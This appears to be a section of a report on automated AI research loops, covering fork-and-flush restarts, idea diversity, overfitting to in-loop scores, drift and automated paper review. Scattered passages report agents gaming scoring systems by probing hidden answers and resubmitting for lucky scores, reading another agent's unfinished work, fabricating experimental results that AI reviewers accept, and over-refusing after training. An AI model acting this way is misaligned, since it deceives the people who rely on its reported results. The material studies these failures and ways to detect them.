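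Repeated runs can show whether an agent stalls because nothing better is within reach, which a single run cannot. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) started eight runs of the same agent on the same programming-contest problem. All eight levelled off, but their final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and much more computation did not close the gaps. Most runs had stalled well below a score that the same agent could reach.

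To find out whether the runs were pursuing different approaches, Cai and colleagues drew a map of the submitted programs:

1. They took up to 51 programs from each run, spread evenly over time, and removed exact copies.
2. A language model rewrote each program as a description of what it does, so that similar coding style would not make two programs look alike.
3. A language model compared the descriptions in groups of three and ranked the pairs by how similar their approaches were.
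4. An algorithm placed the programs on a flat map so that the distances matched these rankings as well as possible.

To check the maps, Cai and colleagues placed the programs using only four fifths of the comparisons. Averaged over five tasks, the maps agreed with 85% of the remaining comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

On the contest problem, each run's programs mostly stayed in one of five regions, which Cai and colleagues call *idea basins*. Some clustering is unsurprising, because agents usually edit their previous program instead of writing a new one. The number of basins also depends on the clustering method, and on a scheduling task the regions overlapped heavily. It is more informative that a run's basin was sometimes related to how well it did. On another contest problem, AHC014, the two best runs shared one basin and all the others were in a second.

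### Fork-and-flush, step by step

Cai and colleagues then tested a way to get agents out of a basin. *Forking* means continuing from the same point with several agents at once. *Flushing* means deleting the conversation history, which contains the agent's earlier reasoning, while keeping all its files. The combined method works as follows:

1. Four agents start with empty folders, and each gets about 6% of the total budget.
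2. The agent with the highest score becomes the leader and works alone until the loop has used 33% of the budget.
3. Four new agents each receive a copy of the leader's files but none of its conversation. Each again gets about 6% of the budget.
4. The best of the four becomes the new leader, and the method discards the others.
5. The leader works alone until 66% of the budget is gone. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat, and the final leader uses whatever is left.

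The method spends more than half of its budget on branches it later discards. The comparison is fair because the alternatives had the same total budget. A *single run* spent it all on one agent, and *best of four* split it equally among four separate agents and kept the best result. The 13 tasks included packing shapes, speeding up code and locating a source of groundwater pollution. Cai and colleagues measured model usage in credits. At about a dollar per 100 credits, a run cost roughly $60 to $1,000.

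The table shows average scores on five of the tasks and on all 13. Each task has its own scale, so for the overall average Cai and colleagues rescaled each task's scores to put the worst run at 0 and the best at 1.

| Task | Single run | Best of four | Fork-and-flush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problem AHC014 | 23.7 | 20.7 | 57.5 |
| Finding the best order for 1,000 items | 24.6 | 26.2 | 49.5 |
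| Packing irregular shapes | 88.6 | 90.7 | 94.4 |
| Placing relay stations | 72.59 | 72.74 | 72.81 |
| Solving encryption puzzles | 155.3 | 141.1 | 144.6 |
| All 13 tasks, rescaled | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Fork-and-flush had the best average on 12 of the 13 tasks. The rescaling makes some of these wins look larger than they are, because a 0.2-point difference on the relay task can count as much as a 30-point difference on AHC014. But some of the gains are very large even without rescaling.

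Fork-and-flush solved fewer of the encryption puzzles than a single run did. The agent had to recover hidden numbers from 200 instances of a problem used in cryptography, and it solved 145 on average with fork-and-flush and 155 in a single run. Some steps in this task ran for up to two days, so working for a long time without interruption may have mattered more than a fresh approach. Flushing without forking also lowered the score, to 148, which suggests that the deleted conversation contained something useful.

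Cai and colleagues tested each half of the method separately on 11 of the tasks. The rescaled average was 0.45 for a single run, 0.55 with flushing alone, 0.57 with forking alone and 0.71 with both. Although flushing alone raised the average, it made results worse on five of the 11 tasks. A fresh start can help or hurt, and forking lets the loop try four and keep the best one. On AHC014, neither half helped much by itself, but together they more than doubled the score.

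A flush succeeded in one of the packing runs. Three of the four new agents stayed close to the old program on the map, but the fourth moved 43 times as far as a typical step between submissions, into a different basin. The run finished at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs. By a second mapping method, the jump was only 10 typical steps, still more than twice as far as any single run moved at that stage. Deleting the conversation made such a jump possible but far from certain, because the files and the language model stayed the same.

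Asking for a new approach did not measurably help. In each round, two of the four branches were told to pick a different approach from the current one and accept worse results at first. If the instruction had no effect, these branches should have won half the time. They won 81 of 178 rounds, or 46%, a difference that chance can easily explain.

### How many different ideas does a model have?

Fresh starts help only if the model can generate other good ideas. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) tested how many different ideas a model could generate by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics, such as reducing bias in language models. The prompt included the titles of all earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them.

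To count duplicates, Si and colleagues used a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The *cosine similarity* of two embeddings a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 if the lists point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. An idea counted as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea on the topic was above 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas, or 5%, were not duplicates, and new ones became rarer as the list grew.

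A simple calculation shows how quickly a limited supply runs out. If a model picks at random from N equally likely ideas, the expected number of different ones after n tries is

N · [1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ].

With N = 200, this gives about 127 different ideas after 200 tries and almost 199 after 1,000. The next 3,000 tries would add only one or two more. A real model produces some ideas more often than others, so the common ones appear sooner and the rare ones take much longer.

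The 5% figure depends on the method of counting. The threshold of 0.8 came from looking at pairs of ideas by hand, and a different one would have changed the count. Later ideas also face a stricter test, because the 4,000th can match any of 3,999 earlier ones. A narrow supply can still contain good ideas. In the same study, the model kept producing the same ideas, but each was new to the expert reviewers, who rated the AI ideas as more novel than those of human researchers.

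The count is also from a 2024 model. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) measured newer models differently in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, starting with 11,683 published papers. For each paper, they collected four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it and asked nine language models for a new idea based on those works. Another language model then sorted the human and AI ideas by type.

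About 12% of the human ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47–64% for the nine models. The models also proposed combining existing methods more often, in 23–39% of cases compared with 5% for humans. Human researchers more often replaced one faulty part of a method or separated two effects that others had mixed together.

Giving two of the models fuller summaries of the earlier papers did not make their ideas more like the human ones. Letting two models reason for longer narrowed the range of their ideas, and for the small model Qwen3-8B, the share of ideas about connecting separate work rose from 50% to 71%.

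This comparison disadvantages the models in one respect by setting each one against thousands of different research teams. The prompt also asked for gaps across several papers, which encourages answers that connect them, although Chen and colleagues found the same preference with other prompts. The models had one attempt and could not run experiments, whereas an agent in a loop can respond to a surprising result.

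Evidence from tasks other than research is mixed. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' first ideas lack variety, and that newer models' first ideas vary even less. Over the next nine ideas, however, models moved into new categories about as fast as people did. If research agents behave similarly, giving them different starting points would be especially valuable.

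*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) measured how far each of 200 human product ideas was from the nearest AI idea. Going from 100 AI ideas to 1,000 reduced the average distance from 0.546 to 0.478, with no sign of levelling off. Adding AI ideas can never increase this distance, so some decline was certain, but the result suggests that generating more ideas remained useful in that range. The hardest human idea to match remained far from any AI idea, at 0.711.

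### Would a mix of models help?

If one model has a narrow range, a loop could use several. To test how much variety that would add, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 language models 100 everyday open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. For example, most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

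*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these numbers lack a proper baseline. Two answers to the same request share a subject, a format and often a length, so they look similar even if their ideas differ. The paper measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with between 20% and 32% of pairs above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs were above 0.8 even with settings meant to increase variety, so the effect remains but is smaller than it first seemed.

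By that baseline, the least similar pairs of models in Jiang and colleagues' study were about as far apart as different ideas usually are, while the most similar pairs overlapped more. Mixing models should therefore add some variety, depending on which models are used. Neither study measured how varied human answers to the same requests would be. The river is a very old metaphor, and people might choose it as often as the models did.

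Newer models still tend to repeat the most common idea. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river, although many other comparisons appeared occasionally. Across 12 topics, rewording the request lowered the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas. If the same holds in a research loop, better prompts would bring out a model's rarer ideas more often without giving it new ones.

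Research ideas from different models may also overlap. Chen and colleagues compared two models that had read the same earlier papers. The models' ideas had an average similarity of 0.83 to each other, while the human idea had a similarity of 0.72 to one model's and 0.78 to the other's. A shared writing style may explain part of the models' higher similarity. It is still unknown whether a mixed team would get further than copies of one model with the same compute, since neither comparison involved running the research.

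### Telling the causes apart

At least four things can make a loop level off: an exhausted problem, a greedy rule for accepting changes, the influence of the conversation history, and the model's narrow *prior*, meaning its tendency to propose certain ideas first. They look the same on a graph of the best score, so telling them apart requires an experiment that changes one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would point to it |
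|---|---|---|
| Exhausted problem | Start many new runs, some with a stronger model | All of them stop near the same score |
| Greedy acceptance rule | Sometimes continue from a version that scored worse | The loop finds improvements it had missed |
| Conversation history | Delete the history but keep the files | The agent changes its approach and improves |
| Narrow prior | Switch models or supply ideas from outside | Approaches appear that the first model rarely or never tried |

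Most of the plateaus on Cai and colleagues' contest problem happened while improvement was still possible, since other runs of the same agent got further. If every run stops at the same score, the task may be finished or may be too hard for the agent. Cai and colleagues gave three small models logic puzzles of increasing size and found that runs ended up in nearly the same place on both very easy and very hard puzzles. Results varied most when a model closed about half the gap between random guessing and a standard solver. Trying a stronger model could help to tell whether a task is finished or too hard.

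Whether an agent has run out of improvements also depends on what it may change. In Safdar and Saadeldin's study, the agent had nearly used up the gains from changing settings, but not those from changing the code. Tierra, the world of self-copying programs, reached limits of this kind without any language model or conversation.

The greedy rule probably holds loops back, but loops can level off without it. Cai and colleagues' single runs did so even though the agents could edit their programs freely and did not have to undo changes that lowered the score. The best evidence that the rule does harm is still the Darwin Gödel Machine, which did worse when it always continued from its best agent, though that comparison had no repeated runs. Fork-and-flush also picks its leader greedily, but it gives each branch time to develop before judging it, so a change that is harmful at first may still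 prove useful.

Comparing forking with and without flushing, which deletes the conversation history, is the cleanest way to isolate the history's effect. Flushing raised the average from 0.57 to 0.71 and improved results on nine of 11 tasks. The history therefore seems to hold agents back on many problems, even though the system regularly replaced older parts of it with summaries.

The prior is the hardest to isolate, because it affects which approach an agent picks first and what it thinks of after a flush. On AHC014, two of eight runs found the better basin, so the model could think of that approach but usually didn't. More fresh starts can solve this problem, but if the model would never propose an idea, the loop needs new literature, a different model or a surprising experiment to supply it.

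### Remedies with and without evidence

Fork-and-flush has the strongest support, from repeated runs on 13 tasks with matched compute. Cai and colleagues first tried starting a new round whenever progress stalled, but 15 of 25 runs spent their whole budget without triggering one, partly because agents kept finding tiny improvements that reset the stall timer. Starting rounds on a fixed schedule avoids this problem.

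Giving agents different directions from the start has also worked, in Anthropic's experiment with nine Claude agents. Access to the literature looks promising, but it has not been tested on its own, because Safdar and Saadeldin changed the instructions at the same time. Rewording prompts has increased variety in metaphors, but nobody has shown that it does the same in a research loop.

Safdar and Saadeldin propose several further changes they did not try. A loop could devote a minority of its experiments to neglected directions, older versions or combinations of failed ideas, an approach they compare to novelty search. It could require a completely new mechanism every few experiments, regardless of the agent's estimate of its chances. It could also develop several designs in parallel and compare them only after each has had a fixed number of attempts. Such a rule might have to be compulsory,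 because their own agent wrote that it should change direction and then did not.

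## Do gains inside the loop hold outside it?

When a loop gets past a plateau, its in-loop score rises, but the score can rise much faster than what it is supposed to measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law. Once the score is the target, a loop that selects by it hundreds of times keeps every change that raises it, including changes that aren't real improvements. Some of these score well by luck, and others exploit a difference between the test and its purpose, as when a student gets better at one style of exam question without learning the subject.

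### How luck turns into an apparent gain

Suppose a loop tests many versions of a program on 1,000 questions, and every version has a true accuracy of 80%. By the formula used above for AgentRxiv's results, each score has a standard error of about 1.26 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of N scores will on average be

80 + c × 1.26,

where c is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 versions, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

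| Versions tested | Best score on 1,000 questions | Best score on 10,000 questions | Expected score of the winner on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.9% | 80.6% | 80% |
| 100 | 83.2% | 81.0% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 84.1% | 81.3% | 80% |

A lucky record also hinders real progress. If the best of 100 versions holds the record at 83.2% and an agent then finds a version with a true accuracy of 81%, that version has only about a 4% chance of beating the record, so the loop will probably discard a real improvement. As with AgentRxiv's methods, overlapping errors make the real inflation smaller than in the table.

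Even without a loop, selecting the program with the best score can produce gains that don't hold on a broader test. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), agents wrote programs to find the DNA patterns that certain proteins bind to, and a small test with 15 synthetic proteins stood in for a benchmark with 53. The two scores agreed for most programs that agents wrote in a single attempt. But in one group of 114 programs, the one that scored highest on the small test did badly on the full benchmark, so picking the best of a larger sample gave a worse result on average. In a second group, which had no such program, larger samples helped until the gains levelled off.

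### What four loops kept of their gains

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, measured how much of a loop's gain holds outside it. They rebuilt autoresearch, the loop that keeps a code change only if the score improves, and had Claude Opus 4.7 propose the changes. Each of their four tasks had three separate measurements: an in-loop score, an *audit* and a *blind* test. The plain loop used only the in-loop score. The audit tested related abilities on other data, and only some of the compared methods could consult it. No loop read the blind test, which the researchers ran once after each run ended.

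| Task | In-loop score | Audit | Blind test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a small language model | Loss on text like the training text | Two other text collections | Wikipedia text |
| Teaching a model to follow instructions | Win rate on 500 prompts | General knowledge; precise instructions | 500 instructions from another collection |
| Training a model to reason | School maths problems | Science questions; harder maths | Another set of maths problems |
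| Improving a program of prompts | Easy science questions | Hard science questions; common sense | Another set of science questions |

He and colleagues divided the audited gain by the in-loop gain, so a ratio of 1 means the whole gain carried over. After 300 iterations, the plain loops had ratios between 0.38 and 0.49. They also ran a random search, which drew its edits from a fixed list of 200 that the language model wrote at the start. Multiplying each in-loop gain in the table by its ratio gives the approximate audited gain. The pretraining gains are reductions in loss, and the others are percentage points.

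| Task | Plain loop | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.142 × 0.41 = 0.058 | 0.073 × 0.78 = 0.057 |
| Instructions | 8.9 × 0.46 = 4.1 | 4.1 × 0.81 = 3.3 |
| Reasoning | 11.7 × 0.38 = 4.4 | 5.6 × 0.74 = 4.1 |
| Prompts | 9.4 × 0.49 = 4.6 | 5.0 × 0.79 = 4.0 |

Random search had much better ratios, but only about half the in-loop gain. A high ratio does not by itself show success, since a loop that achieved almost nothing could still have a ratio of 1. Audited gains are a better measure, and on that measure the plain loops did only slightly better than random search. Most of what the loops gained by responding to earlier results therefore appeared only in the in-loop score.

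The audits may test different skills from the in-loop test, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Someone who practises school maths will improve more at school maths than at science, without any overfitting. He and colleagues checked whether such a mismatch explained the gap by testing 12 edits from published recipes known to work, which had an average ratio of 0.93, and eight edits designed to help only on the in-loop test, which averaged 0.11. The gap also widened as runs went on, although the tests stayed the same. But 0.93 is a demanding standard, because recipes tend to become well known when they work in many settings, and the researchers tried these 12 only on pretraining and reasoning.

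Luck could explain much of the drop in the audit on the instruction task. A win rate near 40% on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If 300 versions were equally good and their errors were independent, the best scorer would appear about six points better than it was, which is more than the 4.8 points lost in the audit. The versions' errors were surely correlated, so the real effect was smaller, but using more prompts would have been an easy way to reduce it.

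### Different lines, the same few ideas

He and colleagues wanted to know what the agents were doing while the gap grew, so they tracked four kinds of diversity:

- *Surface diversity* is the average difference in wording between the code of the 20 most recent accepted edits.
- *Semantic diversity* comes from one-sentence descriptions of the edits. A program groups the descriptions by meaning and counts the groups with a recent member.
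- *Mechanism entropy* sorts the edits into nine categories, such as architecture, data and optimiser settings. It is H = −Σ p ln p, where p is each category's share of recent edits.
- *Corpus similarity* measures how close each description is to the nearest of 1.1 million abstracts of earlier papers.

Over 500 iterations, surface diversity hardly changed, but the number of semantic groups fell by 50 to 70%. He et al. call this *algorithmic mode collapse*. On the instruction task, mechanism entropy fell from 1.76 to 1.18, equivalent to going from about six equally common categories to about three. Corpus similarity rose from 0.60 to 0.72, which might mean that the agent was returning to familiar ideas. However, corpus similarity is the weakest of the four measures, since it agreed only moderately with human ratings of novelty.

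In the pretraining runs, early edits changed the network's design, the data and the optimiser. By iteration 200, 74% of accepted edits adjusted the optimiser or the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes in response to its errors. Late in one run, the agent lengthened the warm-up period at the start of training from 200 steps to 240, then shortened it to 220 about thirty iterations later. The search had narrowed, but it would still have looked busy and varied to anyone who monitored only the edited lines.

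He and colleagues explain the collapse as a feedback cycle. The language model proposes familiar kinds of edits more often, and small adjustments pass the acceptance rule more reliably than structural changes, which often fail. Accepted edits enter the history that the model reads before its next proposal, so it proposes more of the same. Making the model's choices more random barely helped. The pattern appeared with three different language models and in a loop built on a different coding agent.

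### Reweighting, memory and an audit gate

Their remedy, Diversity-Aware Proposal Sampling (DAPS), adds three components to the loop. The first, reweighting, favours neglected categories when choosing among several candidate edits. At the standard setting, a candidate's weight is 1/p, where p is its category's share of recent edits. A candidate from a category with a 50% share gets a weight of 2, and one from a category with a 5% share gets 20.

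The second component is a memory of the last 200 accepted edits. DAPS rejects a candidate if its description has a similarity above 0.85 to any of them. The third is a gate that compares the in-loop gain with the audited gain every ten iterations. If the two differ too much, the loop reverts to the last version that passed. The agent is notified of the reversion but never sees an audit score.

The table shows averages over the four tasks. The last column shows how much the number of semantic groups fell between an early stage of the run and iteration 300.

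| Version | Audit ratio | Blind ratio | Fall in semantic groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 0.44 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Reweighting only | 0.58 | Not reported | 46% |
| Memory only | 0.61 | Not reported | 39% |
| Gate only | 0.67 | 0.62 | 55% |
| Reweighting and memory | 0.71 | 0.67 | 28% |
| All three | 0.79 | 0.74 | 21% |

The full system lost less than 2% of the plain loop's in-loop gain, so its audited gains were far larger, for example about 8.5 points instead of 4.4 on reasoning. The blind results matter most because a loop that consults the audit could overfit to it too. There is little sign of this, since every version did slightly worse on the blind test than on the audit, including those that never consulted the audit.

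Reweighting and memory never use the audit either, yet together they raised the blind ratio from 0.41 to 0.67. This is good evidence that trying more kinds of change helps gains carry over outside the loop. The explanation behind the remedy implied that memory would reduce the collapse only modestly and that reweighting would do more, but memory alone worked better.

These results come from small models and five-minute training runs, with three repetitions per task, or five for pretraining. He and colleagues also tried one run with a larger, 8-billion-parameter model, where the plain loop's ratio was 0.44, and one run of 1,000 iterations, where it fell to 0.31. Single runs cannot establish a trend, but the problem showed no sign of correcting itself in the longer run.

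### Loops that hardly overfit

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) looked for overfitting in research agents and found very little. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, they let Claude agents improve models on eight data sets, including images, text and census records. The agents' validation scores closely matched their scores on fresh data throughout.

Their explanation is that good strategies are short. Suppose a final model can depend on the validation data only through one of M possible messages. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its measured error rate differs from its true one by at most

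√(ln(2M/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of validation examples. M appears inside a logarithm, so the possible error grows slowly as messages get longer. A short message such as "use a wider network and a larger batch" has no room for the accidents of a particular data set.

To test this, Bertran and colleagues summarised each strategy in at most 32 tokens and gave the summary to a new agent that had never seen the validation data. The new agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. In another experiment, agents learned only whether each attempt had beaten the record. They did at least as well on all eight data sets as agents that saw exact scores, so the scores apparently hadn't helped.

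The agents could still overfit when researchers gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score "at all costs". Of the 102 record-setting models they then produced, 38 did more than 10% better on the validation data than on fresh data. New agents working from short summaries failed to reproduce any of these 38 results. Trying to reproduce results from summaries could therefore be a low-effort way to detect overfitting, although six of the 64 other models also failed this test.

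Bertran and colleagues point out that human research has held up similarly well. When Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image collections in 2019, models were less accurate on them, but improvements on the old tests mostly carried over. A study of more than a hundred Kaggle data-science competitions also found little overfitting.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, traced an apparent case of overfitting to unreliable scoring. Earlier agents had got worse during long runs on Kaggle competitions. Those agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, so a lucky split or a bug could produce a misleadingly high score. The researchers fixed the data split, hid the answers and scored every program outside the agent's reach. With these changes, the agents' average rank rose from the 72nd percentile of human entrants after 24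 hours to the 76th after 72 hours, while without them it stayed near the 57th. Choosing the final program by its search score worked almost as well as choosing it on untouched data, so the agents had not memorised the search data.

The same study includes a matched-compute comparison, which most loops lack. Eight agents that always started from scratch, with the same hardware and time, reached only the 65th percentile after 72 hours. The ranks come from hidden test data, so the loop shows both validity and advantage on these competitions.

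These results are compatible with those of He and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Bertran and colleagues drew their fresh data from the same source as the validation data and used thousands of examples, while He and colleagues mostly tested neighbouring abilities. An agent can become truly better at school maths problems, and so pass Bertran and colleagues' test, while gaining little in general mathematical reasoning. The more relevant test depends on what people wanted from the loop.

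### New tasks, new models and production systems

The strongest case of gains holding outside the loop is an Anthropic project in which agents reduced ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that the best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In most cases, they also reduced the behaviour in simulated conversations where an auditing program tried to provoke it.

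The choice of score seems to have determined whether gains carried over to other tests. The agents had to improve on three to five tests at once, and failing to improve on any one reduced the total score to zero. When Chen and colleagues gave a team only one test of resistance to *prompt injection* (instructions hidden in the data that a model reads), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that test. On one similar test the method widened the gap by 11.9%, and on another it closed only 2.0%. Three teams that each worked on a single test of harmful requests had the same problem, and some of their methods made the model refuse nearly everything.

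Better in-loop scores also stopped predicting better behaviour near the top of the leaderboard. On the audit's prompt-injection scale, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 8.7, a mid-leaderboard method scored 2.5 and the winner scored 2.1. For deception, the mid-leaderboard method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference well within the noise. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each behaviour, so they cannot tell whether progress had stopped or only slowed.

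A loop can also narrow its search because it has found something that works. In this project's work on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic technique, and the winning method still carried over. The loops in He and colleagues' study, by contrast, narrowed towards changes that mostly did not work.

In the experiment that closed 97% of the gap between a weak and a strong model, Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data. Both worked on mathematics, but only the best one worked on programming. They then tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they adapted it poorly, but also conclude that such methods tend to exploit features of the data and models the agents used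 to find them.

Results for improvements to agents are similarly mixed. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a loop that rewrote the program around a language model, using Gemini 3 Flash to choose among versions. On one benchmark, the final program also helped two stronger models. With it, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 points, more than the 1,796 Claude Fable 5 scored with the original program. On a second benchmark the gains were smaller, and for Fable 5 they were within one standard error. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tested whether gains last when new tasks arrive. One optimiser, GEPA, did well on the first set of tasks, but its gains carried over weakly or turned into losses on the second.

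Changes that help small models often help larger ones too, as Karpathy's edits did, but their ranking can change, so the best change on a small model may not be the best on a larger one. In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the two best of seven recipes for choosing training data swapped places when the model grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the third-best fell to fifth.

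### Keeping a test honest

The simplest protection is to divide the data before the search starts, as Hambardzumyan and colleagues did. Agents train on one part, the loop selects on a second, and the operators use a third to choose the final result. They then measure the gain on a fourth part that nobody has used for any choice. It also helps to keep earlier candidates for the final choice. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that found a good formula after about seven minutes, then tuned it on the development data until it extrapolated less well.

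New data from the same source can share the old data's flaws. Wen and colleagues' agents found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so they could score well by choosing it, without the method they were meant to develop. The trick also worked on the harder problems set aside to test generalisation. Only data that someone else had collected for a different purpose would likely have exposed it.

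Audits stay useful for longer if they are run rarely and reveal little to the loop each time. Wen and colleagues' agents had unlimited access to the scoring system and worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. In Chen and colleagues' project, 26 of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating were resubmissions of an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Information can also leak between agents. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one agent read another's unfinished solution through a shared version-control database.

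That study also shows the value of writing down predictions before testing. Its researchers expected one agent's solution not to carry over to new data, but the core of that solution carried over best. Human judgement about which results look overfitted is therefore a poor substitute for a test. Claims about large models also need direct tests. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that no number of small-model experiments can establish that a result holds for large models.

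### When the question drifts

A loop can pass all these tests and still stop being useful because its question has moved away from anything people wanted to know. Unlike overfitting, which gives a wrong answer to the original question, this *drift* may give a correct answer to the new one.

If the electricity loop chose its own projects, it could drift away from improving the town's forecast. One agent might investigate the forecast's errors on sunny days by counting the town's solar panels, and the next might find a better way to count panels in satellite images. Later agents might study which image format makes panels easiest to count, and after fifty projects the loop would be comparing image compression methods. Each result would build on the last and hold up on new images, but the forecast would not have improved since the first few projects.

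Loops with a fixed score are largely safe from drifting off topic, because they cannot change the question. The risk grows as a loop gets more freedom to choose what to study. In Research City, some labs moved to unrelated topics when a call for proposals named no direction. Testing on held-out data cannot detect such a move, because it only checks answers to the loop's current question.

Drift is also hard to tell from the search for stepping stones, since a detour into image compression might one day prove useful. The operators could set aside a fixed share of the budget for detours and regularly check whether any of the findings improve the forecast. They could also ask people outside the loop which results they would use. None of the studies above measured drift this way.

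## Can automated review keep errors out of the record?

Once a paper enters the archive, later agents can use its conclusions as premises, so a mistake in it can spread. Suppose an agent in the electricity loop reports, wrongly, that public holidays have no effect on demand. If the report enters the archive, later agents will probably leave holidays out of their forecasts. Those forecasts will be worse than they could be, even if the later agents' own experiments contain no errors.

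A score loop uses its scoring script to select what to keep. A loop that writes papers needs a different filter, and an automated reviewer is the cheapest one.

### Five reviews and a decision

The AI Scientist's reviewer is a language model that reads the finished paper and follows the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It writes five reviews, each with scores and a list of strengths and weaknesses. The model then acts as an area chair, the person who weighs the reviews at a conference, and makes a final decision.

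Lu and colleagues compared these decisions with ICLR's actual decisions. The fairest test used papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. The human baseline came from a 2021 experiment that measured how well NeurIPS reviewers agreed with each other.

| | Automated reviewer (ICLR 2025) | Human reviewers (NeurIPS 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| False positive rate | 0.52 | 0.17 |
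| False negative rate | 0.17 | 0.52 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of conference-rejected papers that the reviewer accepted. The *false negative rate* is the share of conference-accepted papers that the reviewer rejected. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the reviewer's success rates on the two groups, here (0.48 + 0.83)/2.

Lu and colleagues conclude that their automated reviewer performs about as well as humans. Its balanced accuracy is similar, but it accepted about half of the papers the conference had rejected, whereas the human reviewers rejected about half of the papers that others had accepted. The two sets of figures come from different conferences and years, so the contrast may be partly a coincidence. For an archive, accepting bad papers is usually worse than rejecting good ones, because later work relies on them. Operators could raise the acceptance threshold, but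 they would then lose more good papers.

### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose a loop produces 1,000 papers and 100 of them deserve acceptance. With the error rates above, the automated reviewer accepts 83 of those 100, but also 468 of the other 900. Only 83 of the 551 accepted papers, or 15%, deserve their place. In general, if a share p of submissions deserves acceptance, the share among accepted papers is

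p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α],

where α is the false positive rate and β the false negative rate. If half of the submissions deserve acceptance, the result is 61%.

Now suppose an independent team also tries to replicate each accepted paper, and that 90% of deserving papers and 10% of the others pass this check.

| Deserving papers among submissions | After automated review | With the human error rates | After automated review and replication | After replication alone |
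|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 24% | 61% | 50% |
| 50% | 61% | 74% | 93% | 90% |

Replication is much stronger evidence than the automated review. Passing replication multiplies the odds that a paper deserves acceptance by 0.9/0.1 = 9, while passing the review multiplies them by only 0.83/0.52, or about 1.6. The review still saves effort, since the team has to replicate 551 papers instead of 1,000.

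These differences grow when results build on each other. Suppose a new result depends on three accepted papers and fails if any of them is wrong. If each has a 61% chance of being right, independently of the others, all three are right only 23% of the time. If each has a 93% chance, all three are right about 80% of the time.

"Deserve" here means only that human reviewers at ICLR accepted the paper. Human reviewers often disagree with each other, and they also judge whether a paper is clear and interesting, so some papers that count as undeserving are sound and some accepted ones are wrong. The replication step simplifies further by treating deserving papers as the ones whose results hold up. The percentages therefore illustrate how a weak filter behaves, not how many false papers a real archive would contain.

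### Papers about experiments that never happened

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) built an agent that writes machine learning papers around invented results, without running any experiments, and had three OpenAI models review the papers. To set a realistic bar for acceptance, they first had the models review 200 real ICLR submissions and chose the cutoff score that came closest to reproducing the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%.

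Between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers passed, depending on how the agent presented its results. With a slightly lower threshold, up to 82% passed. The fabricated papers did at least as well as real submissions, so passing the review was no evidence that an experiment had taken place.

At least one reviewer questioned the integrity of 31–52% of the papers, again depending on the presentation, but these concerns often had little effect on the score. Of the three models, o3 raised concerns most often, yet it still gave an accepting score to 26–52% of the papers it flagged.

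Jiang and colleagues then told the models to check for fabrication while reviewing, and tested this on 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. The share of papers with a warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. When judging whether a paper was fabricated, o3 was right 67% of the time, and the other two models did no better than guessing. o3 caught 82% of the fabricated papers but also flagged 45% of the real ones, so automatically rejecting flagged papers would have removed much honest work.

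These models are now well out of date, and the reviewers could neither search the literature nor run code. Newer models are surely better readers, but a carefully invented table can look exactly like a real one, so better reading alone can't catch every fabrication.

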